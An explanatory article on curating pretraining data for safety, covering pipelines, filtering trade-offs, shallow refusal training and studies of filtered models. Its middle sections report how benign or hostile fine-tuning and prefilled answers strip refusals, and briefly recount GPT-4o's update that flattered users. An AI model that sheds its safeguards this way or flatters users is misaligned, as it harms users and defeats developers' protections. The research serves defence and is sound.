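# Designing Training Data for Safety in Multimodal, Multilingual Language Models

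## What does it mean to design training data for safety?

A large language model is a program that predicts the next piece of a text from the pieces before it. Newer models do the same with text mixed with images and recordings. A model gains nearly all its knowledge in pretraining, the first and longest stage of training, when it learns to make these predictions on trillions of words that its developers gathered, mostly from the public web. The web contains bomb recipes and people's home addresses as well as chemistry lectures and medical advice, and a model trained on all of it can reproduce much of it.

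Developers have usually addressed safety after a model's initial training, by training it further to refuse certain requests or by adding a second program that blocks bad answers. Designing the training data for safety means doing part of this work earlier. Before assembling the data, developers decide what the model should not learn, or should learn only in a certain form. They then collect, remove, rewrite, label and order the data accordingly.

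### From web crawl to assistant

The raw material is usually a crawl, a bulk copy of web pages such as those the nonprofit Common Crawl publishes. Few teams start from scratch. Marin, an open model-building project, combined 152 open datasets, many of them descended from the same public crawls. Held (2026) reports in *Curating 25 Trillion Tokens for LLM Pretraining* that the starting collection contained 18.71 billion documents, or 25.25 trillion tokens. A token is the unit a model reads and predicts, which in text is a word or part of one.

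At the collection step, developers choose sites, languages and licenses. They also choose whether to keep a record of each document's origin, which they may need later. *Apertus v1.5 Technical Report* (Xu, Turki and colleagues, 2026) describes an open Swiss model family for text, images and sound, whose developers wanted to respect website owners who had opted out of crawling. For images, they could do so only where a dataset still listed the page on which the image had appeared.

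The next step is deduplication. Marin's pipeline removed 2.33 billion duplicate documents, totaling 2.13 trillion tokens. Teams do this partly to save computation, but models are also more likely to memorize repeated text, so deduplication helps protect privacy, as Wang, Zhang and colleagues note in *A Comprehensive Survey in LLM(-Agent) Full Stack Safety* (2025). A related step removes the answers to benchmark tests, which made up another 13.66 billion tokens at Marin. This matters for safety because a model that has memorized a safety test will pass it whether or not the model is safe.

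Then a classifier, a small model that sorts documents, scores each page for quality, and the team favors pages with high scores. Safety filtering usually happens at about this stage too. *When Should We Introduce Safety Interventions During Pretraining?* (2026) describes the usual practice as removing a small amount of material with simple rules, such as lists of blocked web addresses or profanities. Some teams add a classifier for harmful content.

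After filtering the documents, developers decide how much of each kind to include in the training mix. Marin sorted its documents into 40 topics and five quality bands, which makes 200 buckets, and trained just over 1,000 small trial models to learn how the proportions of the buckets affect benchmark scores. This method selects the proportions that score best on the benchmarks. If none of the benchmarks measures safety, the selection doesn't take safety into account, however carefully developers filtered the documents earlier.

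A model trains on the pretraining mixture in a set order. The smaller Apertus 1.5 model trained on about 3.6 trillion tokens in two stages, then on 403 billion more in a "cooldown". In a cooldown, developers lower the learning rate, which governs how much each example changes the model, and switch to higher-quality data. For Apertus, this meant less general web text and much more mathematics and code. Choosing the order is a safety decision. *When Should We Introduce Safety Interventions During Pretraining?* found that introducing safety data early, at the start or a fifth of the way through, worked better, at least for a model in ordinary use. Developers also have to make this decision in advance. The Apertus team froze its list of datasets before each stage, because a change midway would have shifted the sampling plan and silently repeated or skipped documents. If developers notice a problem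 after the freeze, they normally have to wait until the next stage to fix it, and by then the model has trained on the flawed data.

Pretraining produces a base model, which continues text but does not reliably follow instructions. Post-training turns it into an assistant. Developers show it example conversations, train it on preferences between answers, and reward it for correct solutions. Most refusal training happens at this stage. The two stages can overlap, since the cooldown phase of Apertus's pretraining already included roughly 3 billion tokens of instruction-style data.

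### Images and sound as tokens

A model that handles several media needs them in a common format. Apertus 1.5, for example, has a text vocabulary of 131,072 entries, to which its developers added 131,072 codes for images and 4,096 for sound.

An image tokenizer cuts a picture into blocks of 16 by 16 pixels and replaces each block with one code. A picture of 512 by 512 pixels becomes a grid of 32 by 32 codes, which is 1,024 tokens, or about as many as 750 words of English. The audio tokenizer emits one code for every 600 samples of a recording, at 24,000 samples a second. That makes 40 tokens a second and 2,400 a minute. Markers show where a picture starts and stops and where each row of it ends, and a caption sits beside it in the same sequence as ordinary text tokens. Xu and colleagues compare a tokenized image to a document in a language new to the model. (Other designs skip the codes and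 feed the model continuous numbers, either from a separate vision program or straight from the pixels.)

A list of banned words can't match anything in a sequence of image codes, so developers have to check images before tokenizing them. The Apertus team tokenizes its images and recordings once and reuses the result in later training runs, so any harmful content the check misses can end up in those runs too. The team ran its own multilingual toxicity filters on the text, but for the content of images and audio it relied on whatever filtering the datasets' publishers had done.

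### The five levers

In safety-by-design curation, developers set safety requirements before they assemble the corpus, then choose, transform, label and order the training data to meet them. They have five ways to do this.

- Sourcing: which sites, archives and datasets to draw on. Small differences in the rule can matter enormously. For MINT-1T, a huge collection of web documents with their images, the Apertus team could have admitted only sites that appear in a database of crawling permissions, at a loss of roughly 96% of the collection. It excluded the sites known to have opted out instead, and lost about 2%.
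- Removal: dropping a document, or part of one, such as a phone number.
- Rewriting: keeping the document and changing it. *Building Safer AI from the Ground Up*, a proposal that began as a course project, has an existing language model score every document for an unwanted trait such as deceptiveness. The worst documents go, and the middling ones get a rewrite. Its author had not yet trained a model on the result.
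- Labeling: leaving harmful text in and attaching a tag to it, so that the model can learn to tell it from the rest.
- Ordering: when in training a document comes up, and how often.

A document can pass every check and still be a problem because of what else is in the corpus. *Safety by Design for Generative AI* (2024), a guide from Thorn, a nonprofit that builds technology against child sexual abuse, gives a clear example. Some image generators can combine concepts they learned separately, so training on both ordinary photographs of children and legal adult pornography may be enough for a model to produce abuse imagery that the training set never contained. Thorn asks developers of open models to keep the two apart.

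Removal and rewriting both depend on finding the right documents. Two measures of how well a filter does this are recall, the share of harmful items it catches, and precision, the share of the items it removes that are harmful. If a million pages include 1,000 harmful ones, and a filter removes 1,500 pages, of which 900 are harmful, its recall is 90% and its precision is 60%. It leaves in 100 harmful pages and removes 600 harmless ones. A stricter threshold raises recall but usually lowers precision. Average scores can hide differences between groups and languages. Thorn warns that a detector may find abuse images of light-skinned children more readily than those of dark-skinned children, and it asks for detection in every language in the data.

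### What counts as "after the fact"

People use "filter" for at least three other things: a check on a finished corpus, a change to a finished model and a screen on the model's output.

Checking a finished corpus can change what the model learns only by removing text. If the check discards half of the text in some language, nobody is still collecting more. Changing a finished model, for instance by training it to refuse requests, means working against knowledge it already has. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of research on models' internal workings, distinguishes data filtering, which limits the dangerous capabilities a model acquires, from safety fine-tuning (further training after pretraining), which teaches a capable model to refuse requests. An output screen inspects the model's answers without changing the model. It works while the developer controls the computer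 that runs the model, but anyone who has downloaded the weights (the learned numbers that make up the model) can run the model without the screen.

This is why curation appeals to people who worry about openly released models. Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues (2026), in *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities*, call curating and filtering training data the safeguard that is currently hardest to remove after release. However, only those with the money and data to pretrain a model can use it.

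The definition is awkward to apply in some cases. Suppose a team decides in January to exclude instructions for culturing pathogens, and in March runs a classifier over a web crawl that someone else made years ago. This counts as design even though the crawl already existed, because the crawl is raw material and the team set the requirement before it built the corpus. If the team had instead run the same classifier over its finished corpus a week before training, because a lawyer asked, it would have been filtering after the fact.

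If both routes end in identical files, they produce the same model, so experiments on filtered data apply equally to both. The routes differ in which files a team can end up with. A week before training, a team can only delete files, but in January it can still measure the classifier's recall in each language, arrange to keep page addresses, and look for textbooks to replace the harmless biology that the classifier will remove.

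Continued pretraining is harder to place. The Apertus team did not start from nothing: it took Apertus 1.0, which had trained on 15 trillion tokens of text, and trained the smaller version on about 4 trillion more. However carefully a team designs the new data, the old data have already left their mark on the weights. For anything the earlier model learned, new data can only be a repair. (Apertus 1.0 had filters of its own, so this particular case is mild.)

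### What "safe" covers

*JT-Safe* (2025) describes a single safety filter for information related to pornography, politics, illegality and advertising. These are different concerns, and advertising is hardly a danger. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) lists the removal of duplicates, sexual content and personal data, and leaves harm-specific detection to future work. "Safe data" in such reports mixes at least five aims, which require different choices about the data.

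The most obvious goal is to keep illegal material out of the training data, above all child sexual abuse material (CSAM). Recall matters far more than precision here, because losing some harmless pictures does little damage. Companies that find CSAM may have to do more than delete it, since US law requires some of them to report and preserve it.

Keeping out dangerous knowledge is a different task, because such knowledge can be dual-use, meaning it has both beneficial and harmful applications. A virology paper, for example, is legal and useful, and most of its readers are people one would want reading it. Developers want to prevent the model from gaining a dangerous capability, so they need to check whether the documents left after filtering, taken together, still teach it.

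Whether milder language counts as abusive is a matter of degree and varies by culture. Thorn cautions that cultural differences in content moderation can lead teams to clean some datasets differently from others. Private data pose a different problem. A phone number is a concern only because it belongs to somebody, so a toxicity score won't detect it.

The last aim is to improve the model's dispositions, such as whether it tends to deceive or seek power. The concern is what the model learns from the examples in the corpus as a whole, since often no single document is at fault.

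Rewriting training data can serve one aim and damage another. Recasting a racist rant as an explanation of why it is harmful probably improves the corpus, but a recipe for a toxin rewritten the same way is still a recipe, with a warning attached. Labeling has the same weakness, and it is useless for illegal images because the developer is not allowed to keep them under any label.

Removing harmful text from training data can make a model worse at recognizing harmful content, because the text that teaches a model to produce something often also teaches it to recognize it. *Building Safer AI from the Ground Up* concedes that a model without examples of deceptive language may become worse at detecting deception. Microsoft made a similar argument against draft Australian standards on abuse and terrorist material, saying that moderation tools need to be trained on such content to be precise, according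 to Digital Watch's *Tech companies voice concerns over proposed safety standards in Australia*. Microsoft had an obvious interest in looser rules, but its reasoning is plausible. It supports training specialized detectors on the material more than it supports leaving the material in a general-purpose model.

### Where the phrase came from

"Safety by design" is an older phrase from engineering, but AI developers took it from online safety policy. Australia's eSafety Commissioner, which regulates online harms, used it to criticize the habit of adding child protection to a service long after children had come to harm. In *Safety by design*, an early statement of the idea, the office wrote that retrofitting safety "will never be optimal". It consulted industry, parents and young people on a framework in 2018. In another post, *Safety by Design*, it welcomed the British government's plan for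 a similar framework in the Online Harms White Paper. Howell (2026), in *Is Safety by Design Ever Feasible in an Uncertain World?*, summarizes the Australian version as a demand that platforms design and run their products to anticipate and eliminate harms before they occur.

The phrase came to be applied to training data through child protection work. On April 23, 2024, Thorn and All Tech Is Human, a responsible technology organization, announced a set of principles for generative AI. Thorn (2024) lists nine companies that committed to them, including Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. The accompanying guide keeps the commissioner's objection to retrofitting and applies it to a model's development, deployment and maintenance. Development starts with data, and the guide's first three measures are to source datasets responsibly, to detect, remove and report abuse material in them,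 and to separate depictions of children from adult sexual content.

The guide covers only child abuse, though it invites readers to apply its principles to terrorism or disinformation. By July 2026 the Singapore Consensus was calling for shared pretraining filters against weapons-relevant content as well as CSAM, in its chapter on designing and building systems. The objection to retrofitting is, if anything, stronger for models than for platforms, because a platform can change a default setting overnight, while removing something from a trained model requires either an imperfect repair or retraining.

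### One page, two pipelines

Imagine that a clinic in Kano, in northern Nigeria, posts a photograph of a girl of about eight holding a brown bottle. The caption is in Hausa, which has tens of millions of speakers but comparatively little text online. In it, the clinic warns that a trader has been selling pesticide in such bottles as cough syrup. The clinic names the girl, who drank some and recovered, and gives her father's phone number for anyone who bought from the trader. Two dozen local sites copy the post with small changes.

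A team that leaves safety filtering until last starts by downloading a dataset of captioned images. The dataset lists the address of each image's host but not of the page it appeared on, so the team cannot know whether the clinic opted out of crawling. The deduplicator misses most of the copies because their wording and cropping differ. The quality classifier, which was trained on little Hausa, gives the caption a middling score that is high enough to keep it. Once the corpus is complete, the team runs a safety filter trained mainly on English. If the filter misclassifies the caption as harmful, it removes the whole record, including the warning. Otherwise, the whole record stays, and the model trains many times on the picture's 1,024 tokens and the caption. Months later, a tester asks a question in Hausa and gets the father's phone number. The team adds an output filter for Nigerian phone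 numbers, but this does not affect copies of the weights that people have already downloaded.

A design-first team begins with requirements. The corpus must exclude private people's contact details and identifiable photographs of children without permission, but keep health warnings. The team also won't add a language until it has measured its filters on a sample in that language. So it pays Hausa speakers to label a few thousand captions, finds that its detector catches only 60% of the personal details in them, and retrains the detector. Because its crawler keeps page addresses, the team can check for an opt-out on the clinic's post. The detector removes the name and the number, and a separate image check flags a child's face, so the team drops the photograph. It keeps the warning as text, tags it as health information, and saves it for the cooldown, where good Hausa material is scarce.

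That team's care has drawbacks. Its model never trains on a picture of the bottle, and if the team cannot find Hausa speakers to label the data, its own rule excludes Hausa from the corpus. A mother in Kano who asks the model about a brown bottle of cough syrup may then get a worse answer than she would have from a model trained with the careless pipeline.

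## How does this differ from safety training after the model is built?

Data curation determines what a model can learn, while post-training mostly changes how the model uses what it has already learned. For example, a chatbot that refuses to help with a burglary learned to refuse in post-training. The base model would often have answered, because pretraining rewards likely continuations, and on the web an answer usually follows a question. Post-training changes can be reversed surprisingly easily, which is the main argument for moving safety work into the data.

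### How post-training teaches a model to refuse

Supervised fine-tuning usually comes first. Developers collect requests with good responses, which are refusals when the requests are harmful. At each position in a response, the model gives every possible next token a probability, and the training program adjusts the weights to make the example's token more likely. The penalty for each token is the negative natural logarithm of the probability the model gave it, so less likely tokens count more. Suppose a base model gives "Sorry" a 2% chance of opening its reply to a question about burglary. The penalty for that token is 3.9. After "Sorry, I can't", the model may already give "help" an 80% chance, for a penalty of 0.2, so most of the adjustment goes toward making the first word more likely.

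Preference training uses pairs of responses to the same request, one better than the other. Direct preference optimization (DPO), a widely used version, makes the better response more likely relative to the worse one, and uses a copy of the earlier model to keep the new one from changing too much. Reinforcement learning doesn't need responses written in advance. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes how this works for ChatGPT. The model writes several responses, reward signals rate them on qualities such as correctness, helpfulness and safety, and training makes the higher-rated ones more likely.

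These procedures make harmful answers less likely, but none is designed to find and delete dangerous knowledge. A model could become less likely to give a harmful answer by forgetting it, but that is improbable given how little post-training there is. *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity* (2026) reports that one Olmo 3 model, from the Allen Institute for AI, had 5.93 trillion tokens of pretraining data and 45 billion tokens of post-training data, less than a hundredth as much. *Alignment Pretraining* (2026), which reuses most of the Olmo 3 recipe, reports 2.1 million fine-tuning examples and 150,000 preference pairs. Many of those concern ordinary chat or mathematics.

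Du, Li and colleagues (2025), in *How Post-Training Reshapes LLMs*, compared the internal workings of models before and after post-training. They gave a model a false statement, such as that Seattle is in France, and replaced its internal states one at a time with those from a true statement about Paris. If a replacement pushed the model's output toward "true", that state presumably carried the relevant fact. The resulting maps for the base and post-trained versions of Meta's Llama 3.1 8B were nearly identical, with correlations of about 0.98 or higher. But the pattern of internal activity associated with refusing had changed substantially between the two versions. Post-training therefore seems to have created new mechanisms for refusing and left the facts where they were. The facts tested were about cities, numbers and translations, so extending the result to toxins is an inference, though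 a reasonable one.

### A few tokens deep

The best-known statement of this worry is *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep* by Qi, Panda and colleagues (2024). They gave Llama 2 7B Chat 330 harmful requests, and 96% of its replies opened with "I cannot" or "I apologize". They then gave base models, which had no safety training, a refusal phrase as the start of each reply. With the most effective phrase, the rate of harmful replies fell from 68.6% to 2.1% for the base version of Llama 2, and from 85.4% to 1.0% for Google's Gemma. The base models had already learned from ordinary text how a refusal continues, so safety training could make a model look safe by changing almost nothing but its opening words.

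Qi and colleagues found evidence that safety training mainly changes the first few tokens of a model's answer. They compared the next-token probabilities of chat models and their base models at each position in harmful answers. The gap was large over the first few tokens and small after that. Llama 2 Chat went on to produce harmful content in 42% of cases when given the first five tokens of a harmful answer, and in 57% when given the first forty.

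Training can stop there because the probability of a whole harmful answer is the probability of its opening multiplied by the probability of the rest, given that opening. If the opening has a probability of 0.5 and the rest 0.9, the product is 0.45. Cutting the opening's probability to 0.001 lowers the product to 0.0009, so the model looks safe on any test that starts from a blank reply, even though the probability of the rest, given the opening, is still 0.9. The usual training data don't correct this. People who write example refusals don't write ones that begin halfway through a bomb recipe, and in reinforcement learning a model that always opens with a refusal almost never produces the harmful continuation that would be penalized.

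Llama 2 is an old model now, and researchers have found ways to make post-training affect later parts of an answer. Qi and colleagues themselves fine-tuned Llama 2 Chat on ordinary requests mixed with 256 examples in which a harmful answer breaks off and turns into a refusal. The 42% fell to 2.8% and the 57% to 4.5%, while the quality of normal answers dropped slightly. *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (2026) instead changes the order of the data, dividing preference training into stages. Across three models, this suppressed the tokens of unsafe answers about three times as strongly as standard DPO. The suppression was still 2.7 times as strong between the 20th and 100th tokens, where the effect of shallow training has usually faded.

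*Any-Depth Alignment* (2025) intervenes while the model is answering. It inserts the marker that normally opens an assistant's turn into a half-written reply. The model's internal state at that marker separates harmful replies from harmless ones much more clearly than its state at the last word written, and the separation grows as the reply gets longer. A company that hosts its own model could use this signal to stop a harmful reply partway, but someone running downloaded weights can leave the check out.

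The shallowness of later safety training therefore seems to come from the standard recipes, and better data can largely fix it. On its own, it would be a weak reason to redesign a pretraining corpus.

### Erosion by harmless training

A harder problem is that safety can weaken when someone trains the model further, as companies routinely do when they fine-tune a finished chat model on their own material. In *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety*, Qi, Zeng and colleagues (2023) tested whether this happens even when the material is harmless, which is now called benign fine-tuning. They trained models for one pass over Alpaca, a public set of everyday instructions and answers, and gave each model 330 harmful requests before and after. GPT-4 graded the replies. The share graded most harmful rose from 5.5% to 31.8% for GPT-3.5 Turbo and from 0.3% to 16.1% for Llama 2 Chat. Training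 Llama 2 Chat to follow instructions about images raised its share from 0% to 18.8%. Mixing refusal examples into the Alpaca data lowered GPT-3.5 Turbo's share only to about 20%.

Newer models have the same weakness. In *When Safety Routing Breaks*, Guo, Chen and colleagues (2026) trained models on just 100 Alpaca examples, repeated five times. The attack success rate, the share of harmful requests a model complies with, rose from 6% to 75% for Llama 3.1 8B and from 7% to 64% for Qwen 2.5 7B, a Chinese open model. Extra safety training beforehand lowered the starting rate to zero, but the same 100 examples still raised Llama's rate to 60% or more, depending on the amount of extra safety training.

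Guo and colleagues emphasize that general ability fell much less than safety did. This is clear for Qwen but less so for Llama, whose score on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice test, dropped from 69% to 55%. Guessing earns about 25%, so Llama lost nearly a third of its margin over chance. LoRA, which leaves the original weights unchanged and trains a small add-on, did the least damage. With LoRA, Llama's attack success rate was only 2% after 100 examples, but it reached 45% after 5,000.

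The kind of data matters as well. Cao, Lyu and colleagues (2026), in *Harmfulness Remains Linearly Decodable While Refusal Behavior Degrades under Benign Fine-Tuning*, made 138 fine-tuned versions of eight chat models. Refusal weakened noticeably in 84 of them. Among the LoRA versions of the seven main models, it weakened in all 21 trained on the Alpaca dataset. Training on school mathematics or medical exam questions mostly left refusal intact, though one model, OLMo 2, lost much of its refusal after training on school mathematics. Further training doesn't always make a safe model unsafe, but a customer has no easy way to tell in advance which datasets will.

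These text experiments used English, and safety training tends to be weaker in other languages to begin with. Some evidence on audio comes from *Benign Fine-Tuning Breaks Safety Alignment in Audio LLMs* (Roh, Shejwalkar and Houmansadr, 2026), which fine-tuned three models that answer spoken questions. In the worst case, compliance with harmful spoken requests rose from 5% to 87% after training on harmless recordings chosen because their content was close to that of harmful ones. Training on a random selection of the same size barely changed the rate. These models had inherited their refusals from text training and had received no further safety training on harmful speech.

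### Suppressed or removed?

A model that stops refusing may have lost the ability to recognize harmful requests, or it may still recognize them and answer anyway. Cao and colleagues designed their experiment to distinguish these two cases. For each original chat model, they trained a probe, a simple classifier that uses the model's internal states to separate harmful requests from harmless ones. They then applied the probe, unchanged, to the fine-tuned versions.

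At the last token of the request, the probe still ranked a harmful request above a harmless one at least 99.8% of the time in every version, including one that complied with 92% of harmful requests. At the last token before the reply begins, the median distance between the two groups of requests was 38% of the original model's in versions where refusal had weakened, compared with 87% where it had held. The information was still present in the model, but less of it reached the point where the reply starts. A probe can't show that a model uses the information it carries, and this one was less accurate from the start on requests from unfamiliar sources. But the result counts against the idea that benign fine-tuning makes a model unable to recognize harmful requests. It also contradicts Roh and colleagues, who found the same split between recognition and refusal in audio models but supposed that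 text models lose both.

Guo and colleagues describe the damage as a routing failure, in which the model's internal representation of harm survives but fine-tuning disrupts the path from there to a refusal. In their measurements, fine-tuning made the last layer's refusals 11 times as sensitive to small changes in the weights, but its answers to science questions only 1.2 times as sensitive. Copying the safe model's last-layer state into the damaged model restored 97% of its leaning toward refusal. This is weaker evidence than it seems, because the last layer's state almost entirely determines the next token. Their repair experiment is more convincing, because it used too few examples to plausibly teach the model from scratch what harm is. Ten safety examples brought the attack success rate back to zero in a model damaged by fine-tuning on 100 examples, and fifty were enough after fine-tuning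 on 5,000.

*From Parameter Dynamics to Risk Scoring* (2026) mentions two other explanations of the fragility. One is that safety depends on a small fraction of the weights. The other is that models are "elastic", meaning they tend to revert toward the behavior of their much larger pretraining data. If elasticity explains much of the fragility, the case for curation is stronger, because a model pretrained on safer data would revert toward safer behavior.

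The argument that dangerous knowledge survives post-training does not depend on this theory. Alpaca contains no instructions for robbing banks, so if a model gives them after training on Alpaca, it must be drawing on what it learned before. The quality of those instructions is less clear, because the judges in these experiments scored compliance, and a model can comply with a useless answer. There is strong evidence that post-training makes models less willing to answer, but weaker evidence that a model still has intact expert-level knowledge every time it refuses. The *Deep Ignorance* experiments address this more directly by comparing post-training safeguards with training on data that lacks the knowledge.

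A company that accidentally makes its chatbot less safe can fix it in an afternoon, if it runs a safety test and notices the problem. Easy repair doesn't help when someone removed the refusals on purpose, because that person won't restore them.

### What post-training does better

On April 25, 2025, OpenAI finished rolling out an update to GPT-4o that made ChatGPT flatter its users and encourage their doubts and anger. The problem was clear by Sunday, April 27. OpenAI changed the model's standing instructions that night and began restoring the previous version on Monday, which took about 24 hours. Post-training is easy to revise, and OpenAI had shipped five major updates to the model's personality and helpfulness in about a year, each with new post-training. That ease of revision had also caused the problem. The update added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which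 OpenAI believes helped weaken the reward that had been keeping flattery in check.

Nobody can revise a pretraining corpus that quickly. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) reports that all pretraining stages of a 32-billion-parameter model took about 47 days, mostly on 1,024 processors, and that post-training took about 9 days. It estimates the cost of the 56 days at $2.75 million.

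Post-training has used very little computing compared with pretraining. *mSFT* (2026) calculates that it took 0.3% to 0.5% of the total for OLMo 2, the predecessor of Olmo 3. Training models to reason at length is raising that share. According to figures in *The Hidden Cost of Thinking* (2026) for the 32-billion-parameter reasoning version of Olmo 3, generating practice answers for reinforcement learning alone took 6.5% as much processor time as pretraining. Counting only final runs also understates the computing used, because experiments took over 91% of it in the post-training stages. However, comparing post-training with a full pretraining run can overstate how much computing curation adds. A developer who is going to pretrain anyway adds only the work of filtering, rewriting and labeling the data, but has to repeat the whole run to change those choices later.

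Post-training can also separate two requests that depend on the same fact. Li, Tang and colleagues (2026) studied this in *Beyond Safe Data* using an artificial world of invented drugs. In that world, asking what a drug does is legitimate, even if the answer is heart failure, because patients need to know about side effects. Asking for a drug that causes heart failure counts as harmful. When the researchers removed every mention of dangerous effects from the pretraining data, accuracy on legitimate questions fell from 73% to 54%. But all their models, including the one trained on everything, learned in fine-tuning to refuse direct harmful requests. The models were tiny, and the harmful and useful facts overlapped completely by design, whereas the overlap in real subjects will vary. Even so, a nurse checking a prescription and a poisoner may need the same sentence from a pharmacology textbook,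 and filtering the pretraining data can't withhold it from only one of them.

Post-training can also make refusals depend on the user. GovAI's *Technical Safeguards Against Extreme Misuse of AI* (2026) treats pretraining filters and post-training as the two safeguards inside a model, used with monitoring, access control and testing outside it. A company with all of these could make two versions of the same base model, one that answers questions about viruses for a vetted laboratory and one that declines them for everyone else, but any knowledge left out of pretraining would be missing from both.

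### The two approaches side by side

| | Curating pretraining data | Post-training |
|---|---|---|
| What it changes | Mainly knowledge: what the model can learn | Mainly willingness: which requests the model answers, and how |
| When developers can correct it | Before the run; later only by retraining or a partial repair | At any time, often within days |
| What it costs | Filtering and labeling a huge corpus, and some useful knowledge; a late change of mind can cost a new run | Under 1% of training compute for OLMo 2, more for reasoning models, plus many experiments |
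| What undoes it | Training on the missing material, or supplying it along with the request | Further training, sometimes on harmless data; some manipulated requests |
| Open-weight models | Well suited: the gap in knowledge travels with the weights | Weak alone: anyone can retrain the model |
| Hosted models | Useful for knowledge that no user should get, but blunt | Well suited: the developer controls the weights and can watch for failures |

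The split between knowledge and willingness is only approximate. Pretraining data can teach a model to refuse, as the *Safety Pretraining* project tried to do with filtered and rewritten text. Later training can also destroy knowledge if it goes on long enough, but not the knowledge developers would want to remove. After full fine-tuning on 5,000 Alpaca examples, the Llama model that Guo and colleagues tested scored 28% on MMLU, barely better than guessing, but still complied with 71% of harmful requests.

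## What happens when dangerous knowledge is left out of the data?

A model trained without a body of knowledge does worse on questions about it and about as well on most other things. Experiments have found this for weapons-related biology, medicine and viral proteins. It is less clear how long the gap lasts once other people have the weights and can train the model further. One team reported that its filtered models withstood 10,000 steps of such training, while another spent about $80 to restore the knowledge its own filter had removed.

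### The *Deep Ignorance* filter

The most complete public experiment on language models is *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025), from EleutherAI, a nonprofit research group, and the UK AI Security Institute, a government body. The researchers trained several models from scratch on English web text, some with documents about biological threats and some without.

Their filter has two stages, because looking up words is much cheaper than running a classifier over some 410 million documents. To build the word list, a language model extracted technical terms from 15,231 papers that experts had linked to biological threats. The team kept 6,178 terms that appear more often in those papers than in general biology. A document with fewer than two of the terms goes straight into the corpus, as 91.58% of the pretraining documents did. The other 8.42%, about 35 million documents, counted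 as suspect. In the second stage, a small classifier reads each suspect document in chunks and flags it if any chunk scores above a threshold. (An English word list would let most documents in other languages through unread.)

The team combined the stages in several ways. Its strong filter skips the classifier and deletes every suspect document, which removed 8.42% of the documents in pretraining and 9.36% in the cooldown. A weaker filter does the same in pretraining but uses the classifier to keep harmless documents in the cooldown, where it removed 4.96%. Using both stages throughout required the most computing, adding 0.83% to the amount needed for training. About half of that was used to generate synthetic documents for training the classifier, a step a team might not have to repeat for its next model.

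Each model had 6.9 billion parameters and trained on 550 billion tokens, the last 50 billion of them in a cooldown rich in science. The team tested the models on WMDP-Bio, a public multiple-choice test of biology that is related to weapons but harmless in itself. Always choosing the longest of the four answers scores 46% on the original test, so the team dropped 405 questions that three other models could answer from the options alone. It also made a second version that hides the options and checks which answer the model assigns the highest probability. Random guessing scores 25% on both versions.

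| What the filter did | Threat-related biology, options shown | Threat-related biology, options hidden | Average of four general tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 43.0% | 36.3% | 56.1% |
| Word list throughout | 35.4% | 24.4% | 55.5% |
| Word list, with the classifier added in the cooldown | 34.0% | 26.8% | 57.9% |
| Word list and classifier throughout | 35.3% | 25.7% | 57.4% |

The filtered models did about as well as guessing when the answer options were hidden, but beat guessing by 9 or 10 points when the options were shown, perhaps because general knowledge of biology is enough to rule out some wrong answers. Most of the apparent gain in general ability in the last two rows comes from a single test, in which the model supplies the last word of a passage, so it is weak evidence that filtering improves general ability.

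### Training the knowledge back in

Post-training safeguards have little tamper resistance, which is the amount of further training a safeguard withstands before the suppressed capability returns. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026) puts the best result confirmed by outside testers at several hundred steps of hostile fine-tuning, where a step is one adjustment of the weights on a small batch of examples.

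O'Brien and colleagues trained their filtered models for 10,000 steps on 305 million tokens of threat-related papers. The filtered models resisted this training more than ten times as well as models with post-training safeguards. The same amount of harmless training, on Wikipedia text, did not change the filtered models' scores on the biology test. Circuit breaking, a post-training method that scrambles the internal states harmful text produces, quickly stopped working under the same Wikipedia training. This fits the previous section's account of benign fine-tuning, since harmless training cannot release knowledge that a model never learned.

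The 10,000-step figure comes from the team that built the defense. Developers of post-training defenses have also reported resistance to thousands of examples, but outside testers then broke those defenses much sooner.

*Removing Information Content Does Not Certify Tamper Resistance in Open-Weight Models* (2026) raises a more basic objection, concluding that filtering may add little or no tamper resistance of its own. It reports that changing the parameterization of the unfiltered *Deep Ignorance* model reproduced the filtered model's apparent resistance with little compute. Parameterization is the way a model's weights express what it computes, and it partly determines how easily the model learns. For example, a network's behavior can depend on the product of two weights, and 2 × 3 gives the same product as 0.02 × 300. The two versions behave identically, but a training step of the same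 size changes their products by very different amounts.

This objection doesn't affect the lower scores before tampering, but it makes slow relearning weak evidence of missing knowledge, because a model that has the knowledge can learn just as slowly. Nobody seems to have settled yet whether the filtered models were slow for the same reason.

### Reading the missing material, and planting false material

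A model trained on filtered data can still use the missing information when a prompt supplies it. O'Brien and colleagues wrote 1,000 questions that a nonexpert could answer easily with the right paper's abstract but could hardly answer without it. The filtered models did well when given the abstract. Circuit breaking made models worse at using the abstract, so it complements filtering, but every defense failed when the testers combined further training with supplied information.

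The team points out that a person who can find the right document could read it themselves, which limits how much the model adds. That is fair for a weak model. A stronger one might explain or combine documents that a novice could find but not use, and we can't tell from the experiment how much that would matter.

The team also tried training the models on false information. It had Claude 3.7 Sonnet rewrite the threat-related papers in two ways, one with errors that a nonexpert wouldn't notice and one with wholesale changes that kept returning to high-school cell biology. It then mixed the rewritten papers into the cooldown. This did no better than filtering alone, and it often raised scores on the test. The researchers suspect that text resembling biology writing made the models better at guessing in biology, and that thousands of unconnected errors didn't produce a coherent false belief.

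The researchers think filtering works better for removing precise facts, which come from few documents, than for changing general dispositions. For example, filtering out toxic text has sometimes made models easier to persuade to give harmful answers.

### Anthropic's 33%

Also in August 2025, Anthropic published a broader experiment, which targeted information about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. In *Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering*, Chen, Tucker and colleagues (2025) scored documents for harmfulness, removed those above a threshold and trained a model from scratch on the rest. They drew on a larger pool of text so that the filtered and unfiltered models trained on the same number of documents.

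The headline result is a 33% relative reduction in accuracy on WMDP questions, measured against the 25% expected from guessing. The unfiltered model scored 33.7%, which is 8.7 points above guessing, and the filtered model scored 30.8%, which is 5.8 points above, or a third less. If each model knew some answers and guessed the rest, the unfiltered model knew about 116 answers in every 1,000 and the filtered model about 77. Each accuracy figure has an uncertainty of 0.4 points. If that is one standard error, the reduction is 33% give or take about 6 points.

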